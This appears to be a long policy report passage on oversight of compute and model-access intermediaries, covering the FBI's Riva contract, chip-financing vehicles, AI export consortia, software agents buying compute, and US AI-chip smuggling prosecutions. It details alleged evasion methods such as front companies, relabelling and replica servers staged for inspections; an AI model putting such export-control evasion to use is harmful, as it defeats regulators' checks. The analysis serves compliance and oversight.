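The FBI says Riva misled it. The bureau had given Riva phone numbers of alleged fugitives in Mexico, believing that Riva would trace them with its own tool, according to a press report preserved by News Sniffer. In 2021 the bureau had told its contractors not to use NSO products. Riva nevertheless began using Landmark that year and did not mention it when its contract came up for renewal in November, AppleInsider reported. On this account, the FBI authorised and paid for the searches without knowing that Riva was using Landmark. When the bureau found out in late April 2023, Riva had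 been using the tool for about a year and a half. The FBI's director then ended the contract.

The explanation warrants some caution because the FBI was investigating itself. The bureau had also previously authorised Riva to buy a different NSO tool under a cover name, according to the New York Times text quoted in Slashdot's *Who Paid for a Mysterious Spy Tool?* (2023). It therefore had good reason to ask, at the next renewal, where Riva's new phone-tracking tool came from. The FBI may well have been deceived, but nobody seems to have pressed that question firmly enough to get a true answer.

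In a later purchase, by contrast, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a US federal agency, bought spyware directly from its maker, signing a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions in 2024. The Biden administration quickly put the contract on hold to check it against a 2023 executive order that restricts such purchases, according to Michigan Public (2026). Officials could find and suspend the purchase because ICE had contracted with the maker directly. They could see less of what followed, and it is still unclear whether ICE ever used the tool.

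### What separated supervised secrecy from lost supervision

| | Glomar Explorer | Secord and Hakim | Khan network | Riva Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | The president, repeatedly | Officials, against a ban by Congress | Disputed | The FBI approved the searches but says it did not approve the tool |
| Who knew | A small group in government | NSC staff and the network | The organisers, and later foreign intelligence services | Riva; the FBI says it did not |
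| Who paid | The US Treasury | Saudi Arabia, donors and arms buyers | Libya, the customer | The FBI, through its contract |
| Who could stop it | The president, on a committee's advice | The White House; Congress tried | Suppliers and several governments | The FBI's director, once he knew |
| Who answered for it | The government, in court; no individual | Two guilty pleas stood; two convictions did not | Arrests, and a pardon for Khan | Riva lost its contract |

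All four purchases were hidden from the public, but people with the power to cancel the Glomar Explorer project knew whose ship it was, what it was for and roughly what it cost. In the other three cases, those who might have acted lacked at least one essential fact. Congress did not know that the Enterprise existed. The Malaysian authorities could see a factory and a buyer but not the customer in Libya. In the Riva case, the FBI knew the purpose of the work but not the supplier, if its account is right. This reverses the usual problem of a concealed principal, so an overseer who asked only whom the work was really for would have missed it.

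Paperwork mattered in the Glomar project even though the operation was covert. The project met the first of the six conditions for lost oversight, a concealed principal, but only towards outsiders, and it did keep records. Summa's false registration misled a county for two years, and a single contract then settled who owned the ship. A company that wants to hide a large chip order from its competitors can likewise name the principal, the owner, the source of the money and the person entitled to cancel in a signed document, and lodge it with someone other than the intermediary. If nobody with authority is willing to sign, confidentiality is probably not the real reason for the arrangement. North's network could hardly have produced such a document, because it would have recorded a breach of the ban.

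Control of the budget is a weaker safeguard when money is available from elsewhere. It worked for the submarine because the CIA had no other source of money on that scale, but Secord and Hakim had three sources that Congress did not control. Similarly, if a company's board refuses to buy a cluster of chips, a contractor may finance the same cluster itself and charge the company monthly for it as a service, so the purchase goes ahead despite the board's refusal.

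The Glomar Explorer is still not a model to follow in every respect. Its supervisors tried to hide the Hughes connection from a commission that was examining the CIA, and after about six years of records requests and litigation the public still had only a fraction of the file. Supervision also did not guarantee a good decision, but it did mean that someone entitled to decide first heard the objections of five senior defence officials, who thought the project was a poor use of money. They may have been right, since the ship recovered only part of the submarine.

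Outsiders (burglars and reporters, foreign intelligence services, a newspaper) exposed or interrupted every one of these purchases. This is partly a selection effect, because a covert purchase that no outsider noticed leaves no case to study. Four cases also can't show how often such arrangements go wrong, but they do suggest that an overseer shouldn't expect the intermediary to report problems. It also matters who investigates. Walsh's office could compel evidence from people it did not employ and obtained bank records from abroad, so its findings do not depend on the word of those it was investigating. The FBI's finding that Riva had deceived it, however, rests largely on the FBI's own account.

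## Deciding whether an outside party should obtain, hold or move compute or model access

Organisations that need compute or a model can choose among several kinds of intermediary. These differ most in who owns the equipment, who can see what runs on it and who can shut it off.

| Form | Problem it solves | Who holds title | Who can see the end use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Finding spare capacity quickly | The data-centre operator | The operator; the broker if it asks | The operator |
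| Cloud company | Getting compute without building a data centre | The cloud company or a financing subsidiary | The cloud company, in part | The cloud company |
| Special-purpose company | Raising money to buy chips | The special-purpose company | The developer that leases the chips | The developer; the owner, mainly after a default |
| Export consortium | Selling complete AI systems abroad | Varies by deal | Whoever operates the system | BIS, if the deal needs a licence |
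| Custodian of weights | Keeping a model available or secure outside its developer | The developer has the rights, the custodian a copy | The custodian, if it also runs the model | The custodian; the developer, by contract |
| Access programme | Giving vetted users what they could not otherwise get | Whoever supplies the compute or model | Programme staff and the supplier | Programme staff or the supplier |

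### Brokers and cloud companies

Some brokers find an operator with spare capacity and introduce the developer to it for a fee. If the developer and the operator then sign a contract, the operator knows its customer. Other brokers rent the capacity in their own name and sublet it to the developer. This can spare the developer a long negotiation, but the operator's records then list the broker as the user. An overseer should find out which arrangement a broker uses.

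Cloud companies run the machines themselves, but a separate company may legally own them. CoreWeave, a US firm that rents out AI chips, was arranging a $4.3 billion loan backed by chips for a contract with Meta, and it usually places such debt in separate legal entities, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026), which relays CNBC.

The chip supplier may also have several roles. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor*, reports that Lambda, another cloud company, borrowed $917 million to fund a contract with Nvidia, which is Lambda's investor, supplier and largest customer. Nvidia profits when Lambda buys more chips, so it would be a poor choice as the only check on Lambda's other customers.

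BIS can stop some of these arrangements before they begin. Its interim rule of November 2026 puts chip sales to third-party data centres abroad under much closer scrutiny and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A seller needs a licence if the data centre might supply substantial compute to companies from restricted countries, according to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

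### Special-purpose companies that buy chips and lease them

A *special-purpose company*, also called a special-purpose vehicle or SPV, is set up to carry out one transaction. Investors lend it most of the money and put in a little equity. It buys chips and leases them to a developer, which gets the hardware without paying for it up front. The developer's rent repays the lenders, and if the rent stops, the company can sell the chips.

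An early large example was the special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced in October 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Musk’s xAI Reveals $20B AI Deal That Changes Everything* (2025), the SPV was to borrow up to $12.5 billion, buy Nvidia processors and lease them to xAI for five years. Nvidia was to contribute nearly $2 billion of the equity.

In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a deal of about $35 billion to supply Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with processors designed by Google. Anthropic leases the chips, although The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* describes the deal as financing a purchase by Anthropic. Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, formed the special-purpose vehicle for the deal. Banks lent about $6 billion, other senior investors $24 billion and junior investors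 $4.5 billion.

Atlas became the SPV's effective owner by supplying $800 million of equity, according to 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. This equity was a little over 2% of the money raised. If Anthropic misses its lease payments for long enough, the SPV will sell the chips, and Broadcom, which produces them with Google, will cover any shortfall for the senior lenders. Broadcom wants to repeat the arrangement, and by August it was in talks to raise more than $60 billion in debt for Anthropic and others, according to Dina (2026) in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*.

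In November 2026, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to buy Nvidia chips for SpaceX's ground-based data centres. CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* reports that an Apollo affiliate will buy the hardware and lease it to SpaceX from the first half of 2027. According to UA.News, Saturn Funding Trust issues notes and passes the proceeds to another entity, which buys the chips. The financiers have not disclosed the number of chips, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*.

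A compliance officer unfamiliar with these companies might well suspect that one was a front, because it is new, has little equity, and is buying a huge number of chips for another party. It differs from a front in that the relevant parties all know who the other party is. A supplier should therefore keep the lease on file with the purchase order, because only the lease shows who will use the chips.

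The owner will probably know little about how the chips are used once they are running. A lender mostly needs to know whether the rent is paid and what the chips would sell for. Investors in the Anthropic deal did not get early access to the company's accounts before its planned stock-market listing, according to The Paypers. Such investors probably can't be relied on to notice a subtenant.

Oversight is most at risk when the lease ends early. An SPV selling chips to repay its lenders wants the best price, which may come from a buyer nobody vetted when the deal began. Export law would still apply, but liquidators with no experience of chip controls might handle the sale. A sale can also happen without a default. Meta leases its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana from a joint venture 80% owned by the fund manager Blue Owl, and it may leave every four years. If it does, Blue Owl would sell the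 site and Meta would compensate investors for a shortfall, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*.

Sometimes the chip supplier bears that risk. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a site in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia covers the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the owner recovers by selling or re-letting the site, as Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) explains. Nvidia would then have a strong interest in the owner finding a new tenant quickly, which could discourage it from scrutinizing that tenant.

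### Government-backed export consortia

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems (Executive Order 14320). This led to the American AI Exports Program, which the department now calls the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence". Groups of companies apply with a package that covers hardware, data, models, security and applications.

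The International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce agency that runs the programme, received 78 applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026 and that US commercial diplomats will offer their packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Several companies lead more than one consortium, so there are only 19 lead companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

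The American AI Exports Program is meant to help American suppliers win foreign customers who might otherwise buy from a rival such as China. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium to have an "anchor member" that is a US company without a foreign parent. The anchor member submits the proposal and acts as the single point of contact, but neither duty makes it accountable for the end use.

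Commerce learns fairly little from the application about where the compute will end up. A consortium must explain in general terms who will build, own and operate its systems, but it need not name a buyer or most subcontractors and local partners, and it can leave out end users it does not yet know. The rules ban any subcontractor or local partner that is based in, or majority-owned from, a "country of concern" such as China. But Commerce can hardly check who owns a firm without knowing its name, and a firm with a 49% Chinese shareholder could pass the ownership test anyway.

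These gaps matter less if someone closes them later. Designation does not guarantee an export licence, and BIS can ask about the buyer when a consortium applies for one. Designation does, however, give the application priority in the licensing queue. A faster review is harmless if the reviewer gets the same information, but the same department markets the packages and licenses the exports, so a BIS official may have to refuse a deal that colleagues have spent months promoting. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) raises a related worry, that the programme could become a way to approve deals the industry would pursue anyway.

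Commerce set 30 November 2026 as the opening date for applications from "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single deal. These should be easier to oversee because reviewers can ask about a real customer from the start.

In either type, the model developer may not deal directly with the user. For instance, Salesforce's package runs both Salesforce's and third parties' models through its own platform, according to Stan. A foreign ministry using a third party's model through that platform would be Salesforce's customer, and the model's developer might know only what Salesforce passed on.

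### Custodians and access programmes

Some intermediaries hold models rather than chips. Cloud companies already do this when they sell access to other developers' models on their own machines. An escrow agent might keep a copy of the weights in case the developer goes bankrupt. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2022 for "structured access", in which users reach a model through a controlled interface instead of receiving a copy. The developer can run that interface itself or have a custodian run it.

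A custodian that runs the model can see requests and cut off a user, while one that only stores the weights cannot see how they are used and mainly has to keep copies from leaving. The developer can reduce the risk of a leak by encrypting the weights and leaving the key with a different firm, so that neither firm can release the model alone. This protection is weaker while the model is running, because the machines then need both the weights and the key.

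Access programmes choose their users. The US National Science Foundation's National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, gives researchers computing time and other resources that companies and agencies contribute. A researcher applies with a named project, so the programme knows the declared end user before granting anything. It is harder to tell whether the researcher then does something else, and programme staff need usage records or the supplier's help to find out.

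### Purchases by software agents

A software agent with the credentials to a cloud account can already rent compute. Cloud companies sell capacity through programming interfaces, and for more than a decade their customers have used scaling programs that start and stop machines without human approval. An agent can buy model access in much the same way if the account has a means of payment. Payment companies are extending automated purchasing to ordinary shopping. Under a protocol that Google published in September 2025, a user signs a digital mandate stating what the software may buy, and the merchant can verify the mandate.

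Chips are harder to buy this way. A large server order usually involves a quotation, a credit check and export screening, so a person normally signs the order.

US law is fairly clear that such purchases can be binding. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, programs that act without a person reviewing each step ("electronic agents") can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or read its terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

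The Uniform Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and its official comments treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Agency law reaches a similar result. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it is not a person. A court may still borrow the idea of *apparent authority*, under which a company is bound if its own conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the purchase was authorised.

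Treating the software as a tool and applying apparent authority can give different answers. Suppose a company gives a software agent $10,000 a month to keep a training job supplied with compute, and the agent signs a one-year reservation for $120,000 with an unfamiliar reseller. If the software is simply a tool, the company has bought a year of compute, much as if an employee had entered the wrong amount. If the test is apparent authority, the answer depends on what the reseller could see of the agent's authority. A reseller that had received a mandate capped at $10,000 would have a weak claim to anything above that amount.

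Courts have not settled how far a company is bound when its software does something that nobody intended or foresaw. They also have little guidance for cases involving several firms, such as when one supplies the software agent, another developed the model inside it and a third gave it the task. The firm that gave the agent the task and paid for the purchase may try to recover its loss from the others.

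The most awkward problem for export controls is establishing knowledge. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide what the program's owner knew, the court looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing it. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it works badly for a software agent that reads a customer's documents, comes across a red flag and carries on, because no programmer decided anything about that customer. The EAR's definition of knowledge covers conscious disregard, which might catch a company that set up its ordering so that no person would read those documents. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that was merely careless.

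A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by opening the account in its own name, limiting the software agent to approved suppliers, setting a spending cap that the payment system enforces, and requiring a named employee to approve any new counterparty or long commitment. A software agent shouldn't be able to create a new customer relationship by itself, because that is when a supplier needs a person to question.

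### Acquiring compute in secret

Hiding some acquisitions can be reasonable. A government that keeps a reserve of chips or a backup copy of an important model may want to conceal where it is, because anyone who knows the location can try to steal or attack it. A contractor's name on the lease attracts less attention than a ministry's. Speed may also matter if a site has become unsafe and someone has to move the equipment before a rival learns of it.

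This argument supports hiding the location from adversaries, but not hiding the purchase from the people who supervise the buyer, which is what deniability adds. Telling supervisors does create more possible leaks, but the added risk is small for a project on this scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year. If 100 engineers, guards and suppliers know, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding a supervisory committee of five raises it to about 65%. The increase would be larger for a very small operation, but a data centre usually needs more than a few people to run it.

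Deniability also weakens the principal's position against its contractor. If the contractor keeps the chips or copies the weights, the principal can't easily sue without admitting it was the customer.

### A decision procedure

The following steps apply to chips, rented compute and model access.

1. **Identify the parties in writing.** Record the principal, the expected end user, the owner, the source of the money and the person who can cancel. Stop if nobody with authority will sign.

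2. **Ask whether the supplier could lawfully deal with the principal by name.** If the law forbids it, an intermediary does not solve the problem, and the principal needs a licence or a different plan. If the only obstacle is commercial, such as a minimum order, continue.

3. **Compare the intermediary with buying directly.** Direct purchase is better when the need is long and steady, the principal can run the equipment, and the loss of a chip or a copy of the weights would be serious. The comparison should include the cost of supervision. Suppose a server costs $300,000 to buy and $60,000 a year to run, or $200,000 a year to rent. Ignoring resale value, buying becomes cheaper after about 2.1 years. If checking on the landlord costs another $20,000 a year, the point comes after about 1.9 years.

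4. **Use a disclosed intermediary if it contributes something specific.** That might be capital, spare capacity, a site or expertise. The supplier should be able to confirm the principal's identity without relying on the intermediary, and someone independent should be able to inspect after delivery. A named person must have the power to stop the arrangement. The parties should also agree in advance who may take over the equipment if the contract ends early. An SPV lease can meet all of these conditions. If nobody can say what the intermediary contributes, treat its presence as a warning sign.

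5. **If the principal wants secrecy, ask from whom.** Keeping a purchase from competitors or the press requires only a confidentiality agreement. If the secrecy has to go further, for example because disclosure to an ordinary supplier would endanger a site, the acquisition needs approval from a body that sees everything and has a legal right to permit it.

For a company, the authorising body could be a board committee with its own lawyer, but a board can't excuse the company from telling a regulator what the law requires. Only a public authority with the legal power to do so can approve withholding that information. In either case, the body should be separate from the team that wants the compute, and it should know the principal, the intermediary, the funding, the location and the end use. It also needs the power to stop payment and cut off access. Its approval should expire after a fixed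 period, perhaps a year, so that someone has to make the case again. The first review should come before most of the money has been spent. The committee that supervised the Glomar Explorer reviewed the project after that point, which was too late.

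## Establishing who hardware is bought for: the chip smuggling prosecutions

The first step in the procedure above, recording the principal and the end user, works only if the buyer answers honestly. In several US criminal cases, prosecutors allege that buyers of AI chips gave false answers, sometimes on signed forms. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department jointly announced on 17 November that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The five cases below involve 14 people and one company, so the official count must include defendants not covered here.

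Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the prosecution. A complaint is an investigator's sworn account, which a judge accepts as grounds for a charge. An indictment means that a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's side, found enough evidence to charge someone. Some defendants have since pleaded guilty, but EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also mentions a ruling that excluded key evidence, so a charge doesn't reliably predict how a case will end.

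### Companies with no obvious use for the chips

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used Janford Realtor, nominally a property company in Tampa, Florida, as a front for buyers in China (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The prosecutors told the court that 400 of Nvidia's A100s, an older data-centre processor, went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100 chips and the other 50 H200s. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reported that the H200s had reached China, but this is probably wrong because the government is asking a court to order their forfeiture.

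Janford's suppliers had reasons to be suspicious. The company had never completed a property deal, prosecutors say, and had no evident need for hundreds of AI processors. The suppliers reportedly received payment by wire transfer from China. One of them, Brian Raymond of Alabama, is a defendant, and prosecutors say he received $2 million from Janford. If they are right about his role, one of the people responsible for questioning this customer was part of the scheme. By November 2025 prosecutors had charged Ho, Li, Raymond and a fourth man, Harry Chen, with offences including smuggling, conspiracy and money laundering. The government was still seeking the forfeiture in May 2026.

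Hao Global, a company in the Houston suburbs, was the declared buyer in a case from the investigation Operation Gatekeeper. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. The chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations on false shipping papers.

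The $160 million total includes chips that never reached China. The US attorney in Houston said that agents had stopped about $100 million worth from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that about $50 million worth reached China. Prosecutors would not speculate about what the recipients were doing with the chips. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

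Hao Global had been inactive for ten years when it began buying restricted chips. It operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address and had virtually no assets, yet it paid a supplier in North Carolina $53 million. The supplier would have learned a good deal by visiting the office. Instead, it had Hsu's written acknowledgement that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. Hsu also travelled to North Carolina to inspect the goods, as a genuine customer might.

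More than $50 million of Hsu's funding came by wire from China. The supplier may not have known this, because the money went first to Hsu and Hao Global, whose bank was better placed to notice.

Commerce Department agents interrupted the trade in February 2025, when they stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. That May an undercover agent at a New Jersey warehouse watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Prosecutors allege that the workers acted for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. According to the complaint against him, straw purchasers claimed to be buying for customers in the US or in countries for which no licence was needed. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who runs the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with helping to organise inspectors for the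 relabelled goods and agreeing to tell them not to mention China. Both men were in custody in December 2025.

### An ordinary-looking reseller

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes Greg Lui's company, EarthMade Computer, near Los Angeles, as a solution provider, a type of firm that supplies computer systems to other businesses. Server orders from such a firm would not seem unusual. Prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others used the company to buy more than $300 million worth of servers, gave the manufacturers documents naming permissible end users, and sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore to China. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the servers left the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested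 for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleged that the Chinese government was the customer.

More unusually, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies usually earn money by moving servers, so an overseer who saw those payments should have asked whose money it was. The server makers saw EarthMade's orders but not its bank account. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes one such order, for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million.

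No court has convicted Lui, although some reports call this case a conviction. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026 on three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Federal authorities arrested him on 1 October, and prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because he might flee.

### An order that the seller questioned

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million, apparently on behalf of a firm in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certification that the servers were not going there. According to Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026), prosecutors allege that he, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng meant to send them to China all along.

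In January 2024, English transferred more than $20 million as part payment. In an email that month about an upcoming compliance review, he asked the seller to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai firm among the recipients. Gerut reports that, according to the authorities, the purchase then failed because of a company's compliance controls. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

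If that account is right, the seller's staff stopped a $170 million order partly by reading the list of recipients on an email. The certification had raised no difficulty in the previous three months. But the seller had accepted $20 million before it finished the review, which gave it a reason to want the answers to be satisfactory.

Federal agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and he was still being held without bail in May. Kelly and English surrendered on 25 March. The case at that point rested on criminal complaints, and prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

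### Super Micro and the staged inspections

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker that uses Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder and board member Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The declared buyer was a firm in Southeast Asia that the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* calls Company-1. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the firm as OBON, of Bangkok. Prosecutors allege that the real customers were in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Alibaba received the servers; Alibaba denies this.

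Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often misreport as the amount diverted. The firmest figure for diversion is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

Prosecutors allege that Super Micro insiders took part in the deception. They say Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to place the orders and then helped prepare false records for Super Micro's own compliance team. If so, a compliance officer there would have been checking a customer whom a co-founder vouched for.

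When the compliance team inspected in August 2025, it recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the real machines had already gone to China and the team was looking at non-working replicas. According to the indictment, one auditor was elsewhere at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, warehouse cameras recorded Sun and others moving serial-number labels onto replicas. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

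Both visits were the kind of check that is supposed to work even when the intermediaries are dishonest. They did not rely on paperwork, but the people under inspection still controlled the warehouse, knew the date and supplied the person who answered questions. Under those conditions, an inspector learns little from counting boxes and reading labels. Choosing some servers at random and asking to see them running would have been much harder to defeat.

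Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes reported in December that he is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large.

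Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company said in March that the alleged conduct violated its policies, according to Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle us AI tech*. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that in August, after an independent review, the company said its current senior management had not known of the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who had left by then.

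### Which signs were visible, and to whom

| Case | Declared buyer | Visible sign | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford | A property company in Florida | No property business; payments from China | Its suppliers |
| Hao Global | A Texas company, dormant for ten years | A vacant office; money from China | The supplier, had it visited; the bank |
| EarthMade | Permissible end users outside China | Shipping companies paying for servers | EarthMade's bank |
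| Zheng, Kelly and English | A company in Thailand | Nobody from that company in the emails | The seller, which objected |
| Super Micro | A company in Southeast Asia | Orders too large for its known facilities | Super Micro, and perhaps Nvidia |

Someone other than the seller often knew the most revealing facts. Banks can see who funds a buyer but may not know that a particular server needs a licence for China, while the server maker knows the licensing rules but sees only the buyer's payment. A seller can get some of the missing information by asking a new customer where the purchase money comes from and requiring a bank's confirmation. The question would have been awkward for Hao Global, but it might have achieved less with EarthMade, whose owner could have presented the Malaysian companies as ordinary customers.

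### How many chips

Court cases cover only the smuggling that was detected and could be prosecuted, so they give a minimum. In a 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so such an estimate has to combine reported cases with assumptions about how many go unreported.

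Engadget, relaying Bloomberg, reports that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, a figure that reflects what the operators planned to install. Bloomberg's sources say US officials now believe China has already smuggled at least that many, but anonymous officials' beliefs are hard to check, and the estimate covers no stated period.

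Prices in the court records allow a rough estimate of how many chips were involved. Lui's order came to about $281,000 per server. A Taiwanese case involves 74 newer servers worth nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At those prices, the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent would buy between 4,600 and 8,900 servers, or roughly 37,000 to 71,000 chips if each server holds eight, a common design. The $510 million would buy about 7,500 to 14,500 chips. If prosecutors are right about even the smaller amount, one buyer diverted in about three weeks as many chips, give or take a few thousand, as the lowest CNAS estimate for all of 2024.

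At the same prices, the 2,107 servers on display at the August 2025 inspection would have been worth about $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion, less than half the value of what Company-1 bought. The rest may have been in other warehouses, and some may not yet have arrived. Still, an auditor should compare the count with the seller's delivery records as well as the buyer's list.

Legal sales to China could exceed smuggling. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, about six times the CNAS median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. Sellers had asked to ship 3.4 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000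 for Baidu. But the data list some of the orders as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending H200s to China.

Smuggling still matters because licensing lets BIS identify the buyer and set conditions, whereas a smuggled chip goes to someone the agency has never examined. Several of the alleged smugglers also sought Blackwell processors, which the approvals do not cover. But the policy seems somewhat inconsistent with the prosecutions, since Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling H200s, among other chips, about two months before President Trump opened legal sales of the same model.

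### What Nvidia should have noticed

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of a crime in any of these cases. The dispute is about whether it ignored warning signs it could have seen. Officials say Nvidia should have realised that OBON lacked the data-centre capacity for the servers it was buying. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, said he never got a "straight answer" about how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China.

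Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America" rather than a red flag. It added that owning servers helps a young company raise money and find data-centre space, and that American companies obey existing law rather than the law critics would like.

Nvidia's reply has some merit. Chips are scarce, so a start-up may well order them before it has a building, and lenders do accept them as security. Nvidia also didn't sell to OBON directly, since Super Micro made the sale. But a red flag is only a sign that the seller must resolve before proceeding, and a start-up with a real plan can resolve it by producing a lease or an electricity contract. Nvidia's reply is a good answer to the claim that OBON's orders proved diversion, but a weak one to the complaint that somebody should have asked where the servers would go.

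Nvidia had also described its checks in stronger terms. In spring 2025, four of its executives told Gregory Allen, a think-tank researcher who took notes, that the company checked whether customers had the electricity to run the chips they bought, where they were incorporated, who backed them and whether they had Chinese owners. Allen recounts the briefing in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times examination of the company. If Nvidia applied the electricity check to OBON, it must have accepted a plan in place of actual capacity. If it checked only its direct customers, it left out the buyers most likely to cause trouble.

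The New York Times also found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its global trade compliance team. The number is approximate because the analysis relied partly on job listings and LinkedIn profiles, but even a team twice as large would be small for a company of that size with customers around the world.

Freight companies move heavy goods every day, so the size of AI servers does not make smuggling them implausible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that it did, telling reporters that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and that nobody was going to put it in a backpack. He also said there was no evidence of any diversion, although Singaporean police had arrested three men in February that year over shipments of Nvidia technology. In the Taiwanese case, a defendant arranging a shipment asked for the driver to have a forklift ready.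 Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia employee, and allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China.

The company also argues that diverted systems are a bad purchase because it does not service or repair them. This probably lowers the price of smuggled chips, but it did not deter buyers who, according to prosecutors, paid hundreds of millions of dollars.

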